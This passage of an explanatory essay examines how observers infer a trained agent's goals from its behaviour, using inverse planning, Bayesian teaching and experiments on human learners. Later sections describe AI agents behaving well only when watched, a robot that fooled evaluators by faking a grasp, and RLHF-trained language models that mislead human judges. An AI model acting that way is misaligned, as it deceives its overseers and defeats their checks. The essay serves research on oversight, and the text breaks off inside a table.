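Teachers often diagnose false beliefs from behaviour. A pupil who writes that ½ + ⅓ is ⅖ has probably added the tops and the bottoms separately, so the teacher knows what to explain. In *Inferring learners’ knowledge from observed actions*, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths automated this kind of diagnosis using inverse planning. Their program runs the same calculation as before, but over a learner's possible beliefs about what each action does rather than over possible goals.

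They tested the method on 25 people learning to fly a simulated spaceship. Each button moved the ship by a fixed amount, and participants knew that a button would either usually move it in one particular direction or move it in a random one. Between periods of free experimentation, participants planned six flights by entering a series of button presses to take the ship to a given place. They also reported what they thought each button did, so that the researchers could check the program's guesses. For the buttons people used, the program's best guess matched their stated beliefs in 73% of the flight plans. When the presses were consistent with several beliefs, the program tended to give each of them about the same probability.

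Rafferty and colleagues also applied the method to data from 127 students playing an educational game about cell biology. The students had to keep a microbe alive by buying mitochondria, which release energy from food, and chloroplasts, which capture energy from sunlight. The program used their purchases to estimate how many of each they thought was ideal. These estimates predicted their scores on a later test, and students who seemed to favour moderate numbers did best. This fits the game, because a microbe needs some of both but too many waste resources.

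*Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015) gives a fuller account. In two laboratory experiments in a simple environment, the program inferred people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did, which suggests that people are reasonably good at the task too. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, adds that feedback based on the program's diagnoses made learning more efficient. It also reports that the best-designed games could yield twice as much information about players' knowledge as a game designed without the method, although someone who is only watching cannot redesign the game.

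All of this work treats the learner's goal as known. The experimenters told people where to fly, so the program could safely assume that they were trying to get there. Someone checking a trained agent can't safely make that assumption, because they are trying to find out what goal the agent has learned.

Suppose an agent should fly a ship to the right, but it presses a button that moves the ship up. An observer who is certain that the agent wants to go right will conclude that it is mistaken about the button. Now suppose she gives a 10% probability to the agent wanting to go up, and a 20% probability to it wrongly thinking that this button goes right. If we ignore random slips, the agent has either the right goal and a false belief (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) or the wrong goal and a true belief (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The probability of a wrong goal is therefore 0.08 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 31%. If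 she gives the false belief only a 2% probability because she thinks the agent has had plenty of practice, the probability of a wrong goal rises to 84%.

Her verdict on the goal thus depends heavily on how much she thinks the agent knows, and people are often bad at judging this. *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study in which college students tutored younger pupils about the circulatory system for up to two hours. The tutors could ask as many questions as they liked, but still tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew. An observer who made the same mistake about an agent would be too quick to blame its goal.

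In their own experiment, Aboody and colleagues studied a different misjudgment. They told 20 adults that a machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it, and asked them to choose examples that would teach this rule. The teachers gave about eight examples each and rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7. The researchers then showed each set of examples to ten learners, 200 in all, and asked them which of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would light up the machine. Only half of the learners made at most one mistake. Some thought of rules that the teachers probably hadn't considered, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the letters had to spell a word.

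The examples themselves were good. A computer model of an ideal learner found the rule from 15 of the 20 sets when it considered only 30 simple rules, but from just 5 when it considered 120. Another 200 learners then saw two similar machines first, so that they would know what kind of rule to expect. With the same examples as before, 75% explained the rule correctly, compared with 52% in the first group.

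The study shows how easily someone who knows the right answer can overlook the other answers that fit. The designers of a training environment are in a similar position. If they already have "get the coin" in mind, hundreds of levels with a coin at the end look like clear examples of that goal. The study doesn't measure how well anyone detects a wrong goal, though, because these teachers were choosing examples for people, not watching an agent.

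### When the agent is still learning

Experience ought to correct a false belief, but not a wrong goal. A pilot who presses the wrong button by mistake sees the ship go up and should know better next time. If he presses it again, it becomes more likely that he wants to go up. But a learning agent also does strange things because it is exploring.

An observer can allow for exploration by lowering β, which means expecting more actions that don't serve the agent's goal, but she then takes longer to recognise a wrong goal. In the earlier CoinRun calculation, β times the difference in value between the two directions was 2, and three steps towards the wall raised the probability of the wrong goal from 0.1 to 0.98. If she assumes enough exploration to lower that product to 0.5, she expects a coin-seeker to step away from the coin 38% of the time. Each such step then multiplies the odds of a wrong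 goal by only 1.6, compared with 7.4 before. After three steps the probability is 0.33, and it takes about nine steps to pass 0.9.

Being strict can also lead to errors. If the agent really is exploring that much, the correct answer is 0.33, and a strict observer who arrives at 0.98 is badly overconfident. She thinks a coin-seeker would take three steps in a row away from the coin about once in 600 attempts, when it would actually do so about once in 19. Early in training, when nearly every agent wanders, she would raise many false alarms.

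A sensible compromise is to be lenient at first and stricter later. With three early steps at the lenient setting and two late steps at the strict one, the probability reaches 0.96. This works only if the observer knows how far along the agent is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider can't always tell whether an agent's policy is still changing.

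Their paper also covers how far back an observer should look. Pooling several episodes gives her a larger sample of the agent's behaviour, but if the agent has changed in the meantime, the sample reflects an average of several policies. They prove a bound on the resulting error. One part of the bound shrinks as she pools more episodes, and another grows with the number of episodes and the speed at which the policy changes. Roughly, if an agent changes a hundred times more slowly, it makes sense to pool ten times as many episodes.

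### Improvement as evidence

An agent's learning makes the observer's task harder, but the way it improves is also evidence about what it is rewarded for. If it bumps into a coin by accident and then makes the same detour more and more often in later episodes, something about the detour is evidently rewarded. If it bumps into coins and never becomes more likely to do so again, coins probably don't add to its reward.

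Jacq and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that uses this kind of evidence, in which an observer tries to infer a task by watching a learner get better at it. The method assumes that the learner improves constantly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) object that people and many training algorithms don't improve so steadily. They assume instead that each update changes the policy in the direction that would increase reward fastest.

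To use this, they describe the reward as a weighted sum of features of a situation, such as touching a coin or reaching a wall. The observer wants to find the weights, written ω. For an agent whose policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ, one update looks like this:

θ_new − θ_old = α × ∇ψ × ω

The learning rate α is the size of the update. ψ lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect, and ∇ψ describes how those amounts would change if the numbers in θ changed slightly. The observer looks for the weights that best explain all the updates she has seen. In the more realistic version, she sees only the agent's behaviour at each stage and must first estimate θ and α from it. Sivakumar and colleagues represent the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum, but they assume that the observer knows the learning rate.

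A learner can reveal preferences that an expert doesn't. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver practising on a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that a skilled driver would never be in. Her reactions show which of them she wants to avoid. Once the agent can no longer improve, the observer has no more updates to learn from.

This evidence still has to come from situations that distinguish the possible goals. If the coin is at the wall in every level, the agent collects exactly as much of one feature as of the other, whatever it does. The equations then determine only the sum of the two weights, so an observer could put all the weight on the coin, all of it on the wall, or split it between them in any proportion.

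A more basic problem is that the method recovers the reward that drives the updates, which may differ from the goal the agent learns. For a human driver, it is reasonable to assume that the two match. In CoinRun, the reward came from the coin throughout training, but the agent learned to go right. An observer who interpreted every update perfectly would correctly conclude that training rewarded coins, and could then wrongly expect the agent to go after them. Watching an agent improve is therefore more useful for detecting a badly specified reward than for detecting goal misgeneralisation.

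### The most that watching can recover

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much an observer could find out by watching a learner, even with the best possible method. They have in mind AI systems that infer people's preferences, such as a film recommender whose user is still finding out what she likes, but the mathematics is the same when a person watches a machine. At every step, the learner acts and receives a reward. The observer sees the situation and the action but not the reward, and has to guess the reward function.

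Their first kind of learner, a no-regret learner, loses less and less reward to mistakes over time. In the simplest version, which they call the stateless case, the learner faces the same choice in the same situation every round. Its regret after T rounds is the reward it would have earned by always taking the best action, minus the reward it actually earned. This regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The regret is at most some limit f(T). If f(T) = √T, for example, the learner loses at most 10 points in the first 100 rounds and at most 100 points in the first 10,000.

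An observer can work out what such a learner likes best simply by assuming that its latest action is the best one. If rewards range from 0 to 1, someone who acted on these guesses for T rounds would lose at most 1 + f(T) compared with someone who always took the best action. They would copy the learner one round late, so they would repeat its losses and lose at most 1 more point in the first round, when they have nothing to copy. With the numbers above, they would lose at most 101 points in 10,000 rounds.

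The observer can't recover the full reward function. The proof uses an agent that always picks its first action. If one possible reward function values only that action and another values all the actions equally, the agent's behavior fits both, and no guess can be close to both. Whatever method the observer uses, there is a learner for which her total error grows in proportion to T, so her average error doesn't shrink toward zero.

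A commuter who buys coffee every morning at the same one of three stands is in this position. Anyone who has watched him can predict where he will go tomorrow. But if that stand closes, they can't tell from that alone which of the other two he will choose, or whether he will give up coffee.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a second kind of learner reveals more. This one follows the softmax rule, and its estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. It never stops making mistakes, but it makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones, so the observer can work out the values from how often it takes each action:

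R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(share of choices that are a ÷ share that are b)

If a commuter who chooses by softmax goes to stand A on 70% of days, B on 20% and C on 10%, then at β = 1 he values A 1.25 more than B, and B 0.69 more than C. If A closes, he should choose B about two-thirds of the time. The observer doesn't need to know β to make this prediction, as long as β stays the same.

For this kind of learner, the observer's average error does shrink towards zero. But this guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action, and it is weak for actions the learner rarely takes. It also depends on the learner's mistakes following the softmax formula. The paper notes that softmax choice isn't a model of exploration, although it could become one if β rose over time.

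Training removes the mistakes that show an observer how an agent ranks the options other than its favourite. As the agent gets better at its task, its favourite action in each familiar situation becomes clearer, but the observer sees less and less evidence of what it would do if that action were unavailable or no longer worked.

The results also give little information about situations that the agent hasn't met. When there are many situations, the limit on the copying method's loss is the number of situations plus f(T), because the observer has to guess blindly the first time she sees each one. In a game that keeps generating new levels, she could be guessing most of the time. The results for the softmax learner also cover only situations that it has visited.

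In practice an observer would assume that the agent behaves similarly in similar situations, and this would usually work. A level with a moved coin is like the training levels in almost every respect, so she would expect the agent to go right if she relied on its past behaviour, but the opposite if she reasoned about its goal. If she began with a 10% belief that the agent wanted the wall, then after any number of ordinary levels she would still see only about a 20% chance that it would step towards the wall when the coin was behind the agent.

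## What changes if the observer assumes the agent is cooperating?

The observers described so far assume the agent acts only to reach its goal, as if no one were watching. People often behave differently when someone is trying to learn from them. A driving instructor checking her mirror may turn her head further than she needs to so that her pupil notices. A pupil who realises why she did this learns both that she wanted to see the car behind and that checking the mirror matters.

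A literal observer assumes that the agent acts only to reach its goal, while a pedagogical observer assumes that it also acts to make its goal or knowledge clear. The pedagogical observer usually reaches a firmer conclusion from the same behaviour, but the extra confidence is justified only if the agent is cooperating.

### How a helpful teacher picks examples

The theory behind the pedagogical observer comes from research on teaching by example. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who knows the truth and a learner who doesn't. The teacher wants to convey a hypothesis h and can do so only by choosing examples, written d. Their model, Bayesian teaching, has two equations:

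P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the truth, and α sets how strongly she favours them. At α = 0 she picks at random among the examples that fit h, and at very high values she always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout, so the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would make the learner twice as confident in the truth.

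The second equation is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choices as the likelihood. The learner considers both whether the example fits h and whether a helpful teacher would have chosen it to convey h.

When an agent shows a person what it does, the agent acts as the teacher and the person as the learner, even if she supervises the agent.

Each equation depends on the other, so the model solves them in rounds. The simplest example that Shafto and colleagues work through is essentially a row of three squares. The teacher thinks of an unbroken run of one, two or three squares, and can pick two squares and tell the learner whether each is in the run. When the run is the full row, she has three pairs to choose from. If she picks the first two squares, a learner who thinks she chose at random can't tell whether the third is in, and gives the full row a probability of 50%. The same is true of the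 last two. If she picks the two ends, the learner is certain, because the middle must be in as well. At α = 1, she therefore picks the ends half the time and each of the other pairs a quarter of the time.

In the next round, the learner takes this into account when he sees that she has marked the first two squares. She would do that a quarter of the time if the full row were in, but a third of the time if the run were only those two squares. His belief that the run stops there rises from 50% to 57%, although she has told him nothing about the third square. The rounds continue until neither side's probabilities change. Shafto and colleagues leave open whether people reason through anything like these rounds.

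Three experiments tested the model. In the first, 18 students marked points on a board to teach someone the position of a rectangle. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were in the band nearest its edge. Other students then guessed a rectangle from two points inside it. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew a rectangle with the points in its corners, but those who had picked the points themselves did not.

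The second experiment varied the examples people saw independently of who they believed had chosen them. Twenty-eight people acted as teachers and chose three lines to convey the typical range of lengths in a set. Nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one. The researchers then showed three lines to each of 84 learners. Some learners saw lines a teacher had chosen, and others saw random ones. Within each group, the researchers told some learners that a teacher had chosen the lines and told the rest that the choice was random. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths as belonging to the set, even when the lines were actually random.

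In the third experiment, people chose which of three variables to switch on to teach others how the variables affected one another. The model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.94 to 0.97. When the evidence was ambiguous, learners who thought a teacher had chosen it tended to favour the explanation a teacher would have meant to convey.

However, learners did not automatically adopt the pedagogical reading. In the first and third experiments, learners who had just been teachers showed all seven effects that the model predicted. Learners who hadn't taught first showed only four, even though the researchers had told them there was a teacher.

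### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, extended this model from examples to actions. Their demonstrator imagines a literal observer who uses inverse planning to work out his reward function, R, and favours routes that would lead her to the right answer:

P_showing(route | R) ∝ P_observing(R | route)^α

In their first experiment, 59 people moved a marker to one of three possible goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted that people showing a partner the way would take a clearer route. They did so 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for people just playing. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people showing the way changed direction more often. Ho and colleagues suggest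 they were trying to signal that they were heading straight for it.

In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be harmless or make the player lose two points, and the 58 participants knew which colours were harmless. People who were just playing took efficient routes to the exit, while those who were showing took detours over several harmless colours, sometimes walking back and forth across them. The showing group returned to places they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group, and earned about as many points.

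Even a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which takes every action literally, recovered the tile values better from the showing routes than from the ordinary ones. The researchers made this easier by allowing only the exit tile to have a positive value. Without that limit, the algorithm could have inferred that someone pacing up and down on orange tiles liked orange.

In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) replayed all 464 of these routes to new people to find out what human observers gain. Each person watched one route and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told half of them that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe, which was true for only some of them.

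People gained more from the partner's effort to show them the colours than from believing that the partner was trying to. Watching a route that someone had made to show the colours multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while believing that the partner was trying to show them multiplied the odds by 1.14. If 70% of answers would otherwise have been right, these effects would raise that to roughly 78% and 73%, respectively.

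Believing that their partner was trying to teach them also raised participants' confidence by 3.57 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no sign that this increase depended on whether the belief was true. Participants who held the belief wrongly weren't measurably less accurate, but the effects were small, and the task had only two possible answers for each colour.

### The blue tiles

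A smaller version of the tile task shows where the extra confidence comes from. An agent can reach an exit by two equally short routes, one over blue tiles and the other over white ones. It has learned either that blue is dangerous or that blue is harmless, and the observer considers the two equally likely. The agent takes the white route.

A literal observer reasons that an agent that has learned to avoid blue would always take the white route, while an agent that hasn't would take it half the time. When she sees the agent take the white route, the likelihood ratio is 2, so her belief that it has learned to avoid blue rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

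A pedagogical observer considers what the agent would want to tell her. If the agent had learned that blue was harmless, it could have walked on blue, which would have made a literal observer certain of this. Taking the white route would have left that observer with a belief of only 0.33 that blue was harmless. At α = 1, an agent that had learned blue was harmless would choose white with probability 0.33 / (0.33 + 1), or 25%. The likelihood ratio is now 4, and the pedagogical observer's belief that blue is harmful rises to 0.80.

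If the agent expects the observer to think this way, it has even more reason to walk on blue when blue is harmless, so taking the white route is stronger evidence that blue is dangerous.

| Rounds of reasoning | Chance of the white route if blue is harmless | Belief that the agent has learned blue is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal observer) | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.86 |
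| 3 | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.96 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. The belief approaches 1 because of what the observer assumes about the agent's reasons.

If the agent was not trying to tell her anything, it might be one that simply tossed a coin when neither route was better. Of 100 such agents, the 50 that had learned blue was dangerous would all take the white route, and so would 25 of the 50 that had learned it was harmless. So 50 of the 75 agents on the white route, or 67%, would have learned to avoid blue. In this case the literal observer is right, and the pedagogical observer is overconfident by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on how many rounds she goes through.

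But an indifferent agent may not choose at random. If it always takes the white route when neither route is better, its choice is not evidence either way, and the belief should stay at 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1. Each repeated trip then moves both observers further from the correct odds. After five trips along the white route, the literal observer puts the odds that the agent has learned to avoid blue at 32 to 1. The pedagogical observer, using one round of reasoning about each trip, puts them at 1,024 to 1.

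If the designers wanted the agent to avoid blue, this mistake would falsely reassure the observer, who might approve an agent that will walk across the blue tiles as soon as that route is shorter.

### Taking a demonstration as complete

In the example with three squares, the learner treated the teacher's silence about the third square as evidence that it was outside the run. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* that young children draw the same kind of conclusion.

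They gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes that could do four things. Pulling one tube made it squeak, and it also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a pipe. For one group, an adult announced that she would show how the toy worked, and made it squeak. For a second group, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her make it squeak apparently by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. The children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

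| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children who had the full lesson tried fewer things with the toy and discovered less about it. Their behaviour makes sense if they expected a helpful adult who knew the toy to show them everything it did. An interrupted adult might have had more to show, and an adult who made the toy squeak by accident might not know what else it could do.

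A second experiment with 64 children tested whether it mattered who the lesson was for. Children who watched the adult teach another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children who had the lesson themselves. Those who watched her teach their own parent found 1.31. The children seem to have assumed that a lesson suited to another child would also suit them, while a lesson for an adult might leave out things a child didn't know.

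*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025), a later study of 148 children in Hungary, partly confirms the result. It used a similar toy, and children who had a full lesson tried fewer kinds of action than children in the other experimental groups. The children who had the lesson also discovered fewer other functions (0.72, against 1.03 to 1.34), but this difference just missed the study's threshold for significance. It was significant when the researchers compared the lesson only with free play. When children discovered a function themselves and the adult then told them that this was how the toy could be played with, they went on exploring about as much as children who had played freely. Apparently, an adult's approval alone doesn't persuade children that they have seen everything the toy can do.

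Someone overseeing an AI agent might reason like the children who got the full lesson. After watching the agent carry out a polished series of tasks, she might assume she had seen everything it had learned to do and stop looking for anything else. This is only a hypothesis, because the children were learning about a toy from an adult and neither study involved a machine demonstrating anything. A direct test would show two groups the same video of an agent, telling one group that the agent was showing what it had learned and the other that the recording had stopped partway through.

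The hypothesis is more plausible when a person has chosen the recordings, because an overseer may then reasonably expect that person to have included whatever matters. But a developer who doesn't know that the agent has learned to head for the wall can't choose a clip to show it.

### Which mistake is worse?

An observer often can't tell whether an agent is trying to inform her, so it would help to know which assumption is safer. Milli and Dragan (2019) studied this question in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, where the agent is a person and the observer is a robot that infers the person's objective by watching.

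They proved a ranking that holds for any task in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, such as a score for how accurately the robot infers the objective. From best to worst, it runs:

1. The person is teaching, and the robot assumes so.
2. The person is teaching, but the robot takes her actions literally.
3. The person is just doing the task, and the robot takes her actions literally.
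4. The person is just doing the task, but the robot assumes that she is teaching.

The proof has three steps. First, a robot that correctly assumes it is being taught makes the best possible use of a teacher's behaviour, so a literal robot can't do better with the same teacher. Second, a teacher adapts her behaviour to help a literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with her as with someone who isn't trying to help. Third, a literal robot makes the best possible use of behaviour that isn't meant to help, so a robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught can't do better with it.

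The robot therefore does at least as well when it wrongly assumes that someone isn't teaching as when it wrongly assumes that she is. This compares the robot's overall performance, and part of the difference comes from the teacher's extra help. The theorem doesn't establish which mistake hurts performance more relative to the correct assumption.

Milli and Dragan then tested robots on the coloured-tile routes from *Showing versus Doing*. As the theorem predicts, a pedagogical robot watching ordinary players was significantly less accurate than a literal robot watching people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogical one when both watched people who were trying to teach. That difference wasn't significant, but assuming cooperation didn't improve the robot's accuracy in this experiment, even when people were cooperating.

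Part of the reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model better described only 70% of those who were trying to teach, while the literal model better described about 90% of the others. When the researchers simulated teachers who followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogical robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

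Giving the robot a more realistic model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse for inferring their goals. For example, it might be very accurate on common moves but inaccurate on the few that distinguish one goal from another.

Wrongly believing that someone was teaching them did not hurt people's performance in the 2018 experiment the way it hurt this robot's. The robot applied the belief in full to every step, but people may have relied on it only lightly.

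The last step of the proof is the most useful for someone watching a trained agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent wanting to help. If the agent just acts on its goal, and the literal observer correctly describes how it acts, then no other way of interpreting its behaviour will do better on average. The other two steps require a person who is at least trying to be understood.

### Do people expect machines to cooperate?

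In all these experiments, the people learning or judging believed they were dealing with another person. The closest evidence about machines comes from people who train them with rewards and punishments.

In *People Teaching With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil, 2019), people trained simple simulated learners to follow a trail across a three-by-three grid. According to *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), people failed to teach standard reinforcement learners to follow the trail. The learners often found loops where rewards outweighed punishments, so they could keep collecting points without finishing the task.

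Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for a step forward along a trail and takes away half a point for a step back. A learner can step forward and back indefinitely, gaining half a point each time. A person would understand that forward was right and back was wrong, and would walk to the end. The trainer is using points to show which steps are correct, but a standard reinforcement learner is designed only to accumulate them. A simpler learner that treated each reward or punishment as feedback on the action it had just taken was much easier for people to train.

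In this case, the learner acquires a wrong objective because the trainer assumes it will understand what she means. Her feedback makes sense to her, so she may not see why the learner keeps going back.

Chuang and colleagues studied what people assume about such learners by testing which ones they train best. They recruited 791 people to teach simulated dogs to walk home along a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started next to the door but had to learn to go right from every tile. A dog rewarded only for going home would never reach the other tiles, so the trainer first had to encourage it to walk away from the door and then teach it to go right instead.

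The dogs learned in different ways. Four kinds differed only in their discount factor, γ, which ranged from 0 (only the immediate reward counts) to 0.9. Two other kinds added up or averaged the feedback for each action. Each trainer had up to 40 steps per dog, and some could preview how their feedback would change the dog's preferences.

| Kind of dog | Trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
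|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Adds up feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

Chuang and colleagues calculated that an ideal trainer who knew exactly how a dog learned would need the same 11 steps on average for every kind of dog, so they attribute the differences in the table to people's expectations. They conclude that people assume a student is predictable and responds immediately to the latest feedback. The preview made training slightly quicker but didn't significantly change how often it succeeded.

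The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Small mistakes might matter more when training a far-sighted dog, in which case people would do worse with it whatever they assumed. The dogs that added up feedback came closest to treating it as a comment on each action, yet they also did much worse than the short-sighted ones. That may be because the trainer in this task has to undo her earlier teaching, and a dog that adds up all its feedback needs as much new feedback to change its behavior as it received before.

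If people do picture learners this way, they could also misread them. A trainer who rewards a dog for stepping right and then sees it step right again may conclude that it has understood. But a far-sighted dog could be stepping right because of rewards it expects several steps later.

Both studies suggest that people expect a machine to understand them roughly as a person would. Neither tested whether people think a machine acts to inform them, as a pedagogical observer assumes.

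### What the models assume of a learner

A trained agent is the learner while its designers try to teach it a goal, and it takes the teacher's role when somebody watches it to find out what it has learned. Researchers who model these situations make four assumptions about a cooperative learner, though no single model needs all of them in full.

1. It wants the taught goal. In Bayesian teaching, the learner has no aim except to work out what the teacher means. Milli and Dragan build a similar assumption into their proof by giving both sides the same payoff. In *Showing versus Doing*, the demonstrator already has the goal and wants the observer to recognise it. Inverse planning doesn't need any of this, since the agent can want anything on the observer's list.

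2. It shares the teacher's hypotheses. Bayesian teaching gives both sides the same set of possibilities and the same prior probabilities. The demonstrator in *Showing versus Doing* likewise knows which reward functions the observer is considering. *Show or Tell?* (2020) points out that studies of teaching typically also assume that teacher and learner perceive the same things. When the researchers made them perceive things differently, explanations in words suffered more than demonstrations did, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. In inverse planning, the observer's list has to include the agent's goal, but the agent needn't know that there is a list.

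3. It updates its beliefs as the teacher expects. The learner in Bayesian teaching follows Bayes' rule and knows how the teacher chooses examples. A moderate α allows for some error, because the teacher then spreads her choices over several good examples instead of staking everything on one. Chuang and colleagues' ideal trainer has to know the exact rule by which a reward changes the learner. Inverse planning makes no such assumption about an agent that has finished learning.

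4. It acts so as to reveal its state. *Showing versus Doing* makes this assumption in its strong form, in which the demonstrator chooses actions partly because they are informative. Ho, Cushman and colleagues write that this kind of demonstration relies on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. In Bayesian teaching the learner doesn't act at all, and the teacher simply knows what he believes at the start. Inverse planning needs only a weak form of the assumption, which is that the agent usually picks actions that serve its goal. A burglar who thinks he is alone in the house meets that condition as well as any teacher does.

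## What happens when the agent is indifferent to its observer, or trained to please one?

A burglar who notices a security camera may walk past the jewellery, and anyone who infers his goal from the recording will take him for a guest. Most failures of cooperation between an agent and its observer don't require such cunning.

### Four departures from cooperation

In the mildest case, the agent is indifferent. It pursues its goal but does nothing to make that goal clear, like the CoinRun character, whose network receives no information about viewers. Its actions still serve its goal, so a literal observer can read them correctly. A pedagogical observer wrongly assumes that the agent acts to reveal its state, and so becomes overconfident, as with the blue tiles.

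Sometimes a third party decides which episodes the observer sees. A company might post only its robot's best runs. The agent behaves as usual, but the observer can no longer assume that the episodes are typical. Suppose she watches three CoinRun levels with a moved coin, and the character collects the coin in all three. At the success rates used earlier (95% for an agent that seeks the coin, 59% for one that moves right), three levels picked at random would favour the intended objective by a factor of 4.2. If a developer recorded ten levels and posted three successes, the factor would be only 1.015, because an agent that moves right would succeed in at least three of the ten levels 98.5% of the time. A developer could have much the same effect without meaning to mislead anyone, by deleting the recordings in which "the agent got stuck".

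An agent trained on observers' approval breaks a more basic assumption, that the learner is pursuing the goal it is taught. Training rewards whatever looks right to the people judging the agent, so if they rate polished wrong answers higher than clumsy correct ones, polished wrong answers become more common. This can happen even if the agent has no model of those people and no plan to mislead them.

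Finally, an agent may act differently when someone is watching. Then the observer can't even assume that the actions she sees serve the goal the agent would pursue elsewhere. This is the only one of the four departures that requires intent, at least in the thin sense that the agent must tell whether anyone is watching and choose its actions accordingly. (A researcher can build in a similar switch without giving the agent any motive, as Santos-Grueiro did with a small language model, but then the intent is the researcher's.)

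Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, gives a condition that an agent meets if it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching:

I(B; O | A) ≈ 0

A is the agent's actual goal, B is its behaviour and O is whether anyone is observing it. The formula means that once you know the goal, also knowing whether the agent is being observed barely helps you predict its behaviour. An agent with a wrong goal can still meet this condition.

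Young illustrates the difference with two gardening systems whose owners want native plants in a natural arrangement. One has come to value symmetry, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and readily explains why. The other prefers plain grass, which takes less effort to maintain, but plants native flowers whenever its owner visits. Young argues that the two failures can look the same from outside. That seems too pessimistic about the first system, because its owner would notice the tulips on the first visit. The second garden would look right on every visit, and an owner who sees it only then has no unobserved behaviour to compare.

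### Rewarded for looking right

Developers train agents on approval because many goals are hard to write down as a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. In their method, a person sees two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that comes closer to the task. A neural network learns a reward function that predicts these choices:

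P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the network assigns to the two clips. The formula is the softmax rule from inverse planning with the roles swapped, so the computer infers what the person wants from what she chooses. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that she answers at random. While the agent trains on the predicted reward, people compare more clips and the network updates its predictions.

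Agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robot tasks. Human approval can also be a better training signal than a score. In a driving game, agents trained on human judgments did better than comparable agents trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars.

But the predicted reward can reflect only what people notice in the clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp on camera. The evaluators couldn't judge depth well enough to see the gap. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

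For a viewer who couldn't see the gap, the likelihood ratio between "grasp the object" and "look as if you are grasping it" was close to 1. The lines let her tell the two objectives apart in the same scene, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. An observer of an approval-trained agent therefore has an advantage only if she notices something the judges in training missed.

People who judge language models have a similar problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains on a score meant to stand in for people's approval. In a reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In a programming task, it had to write a working program.

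The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups were better placed to judge than someone who only watches, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training | Share of all judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
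|---|---|---|
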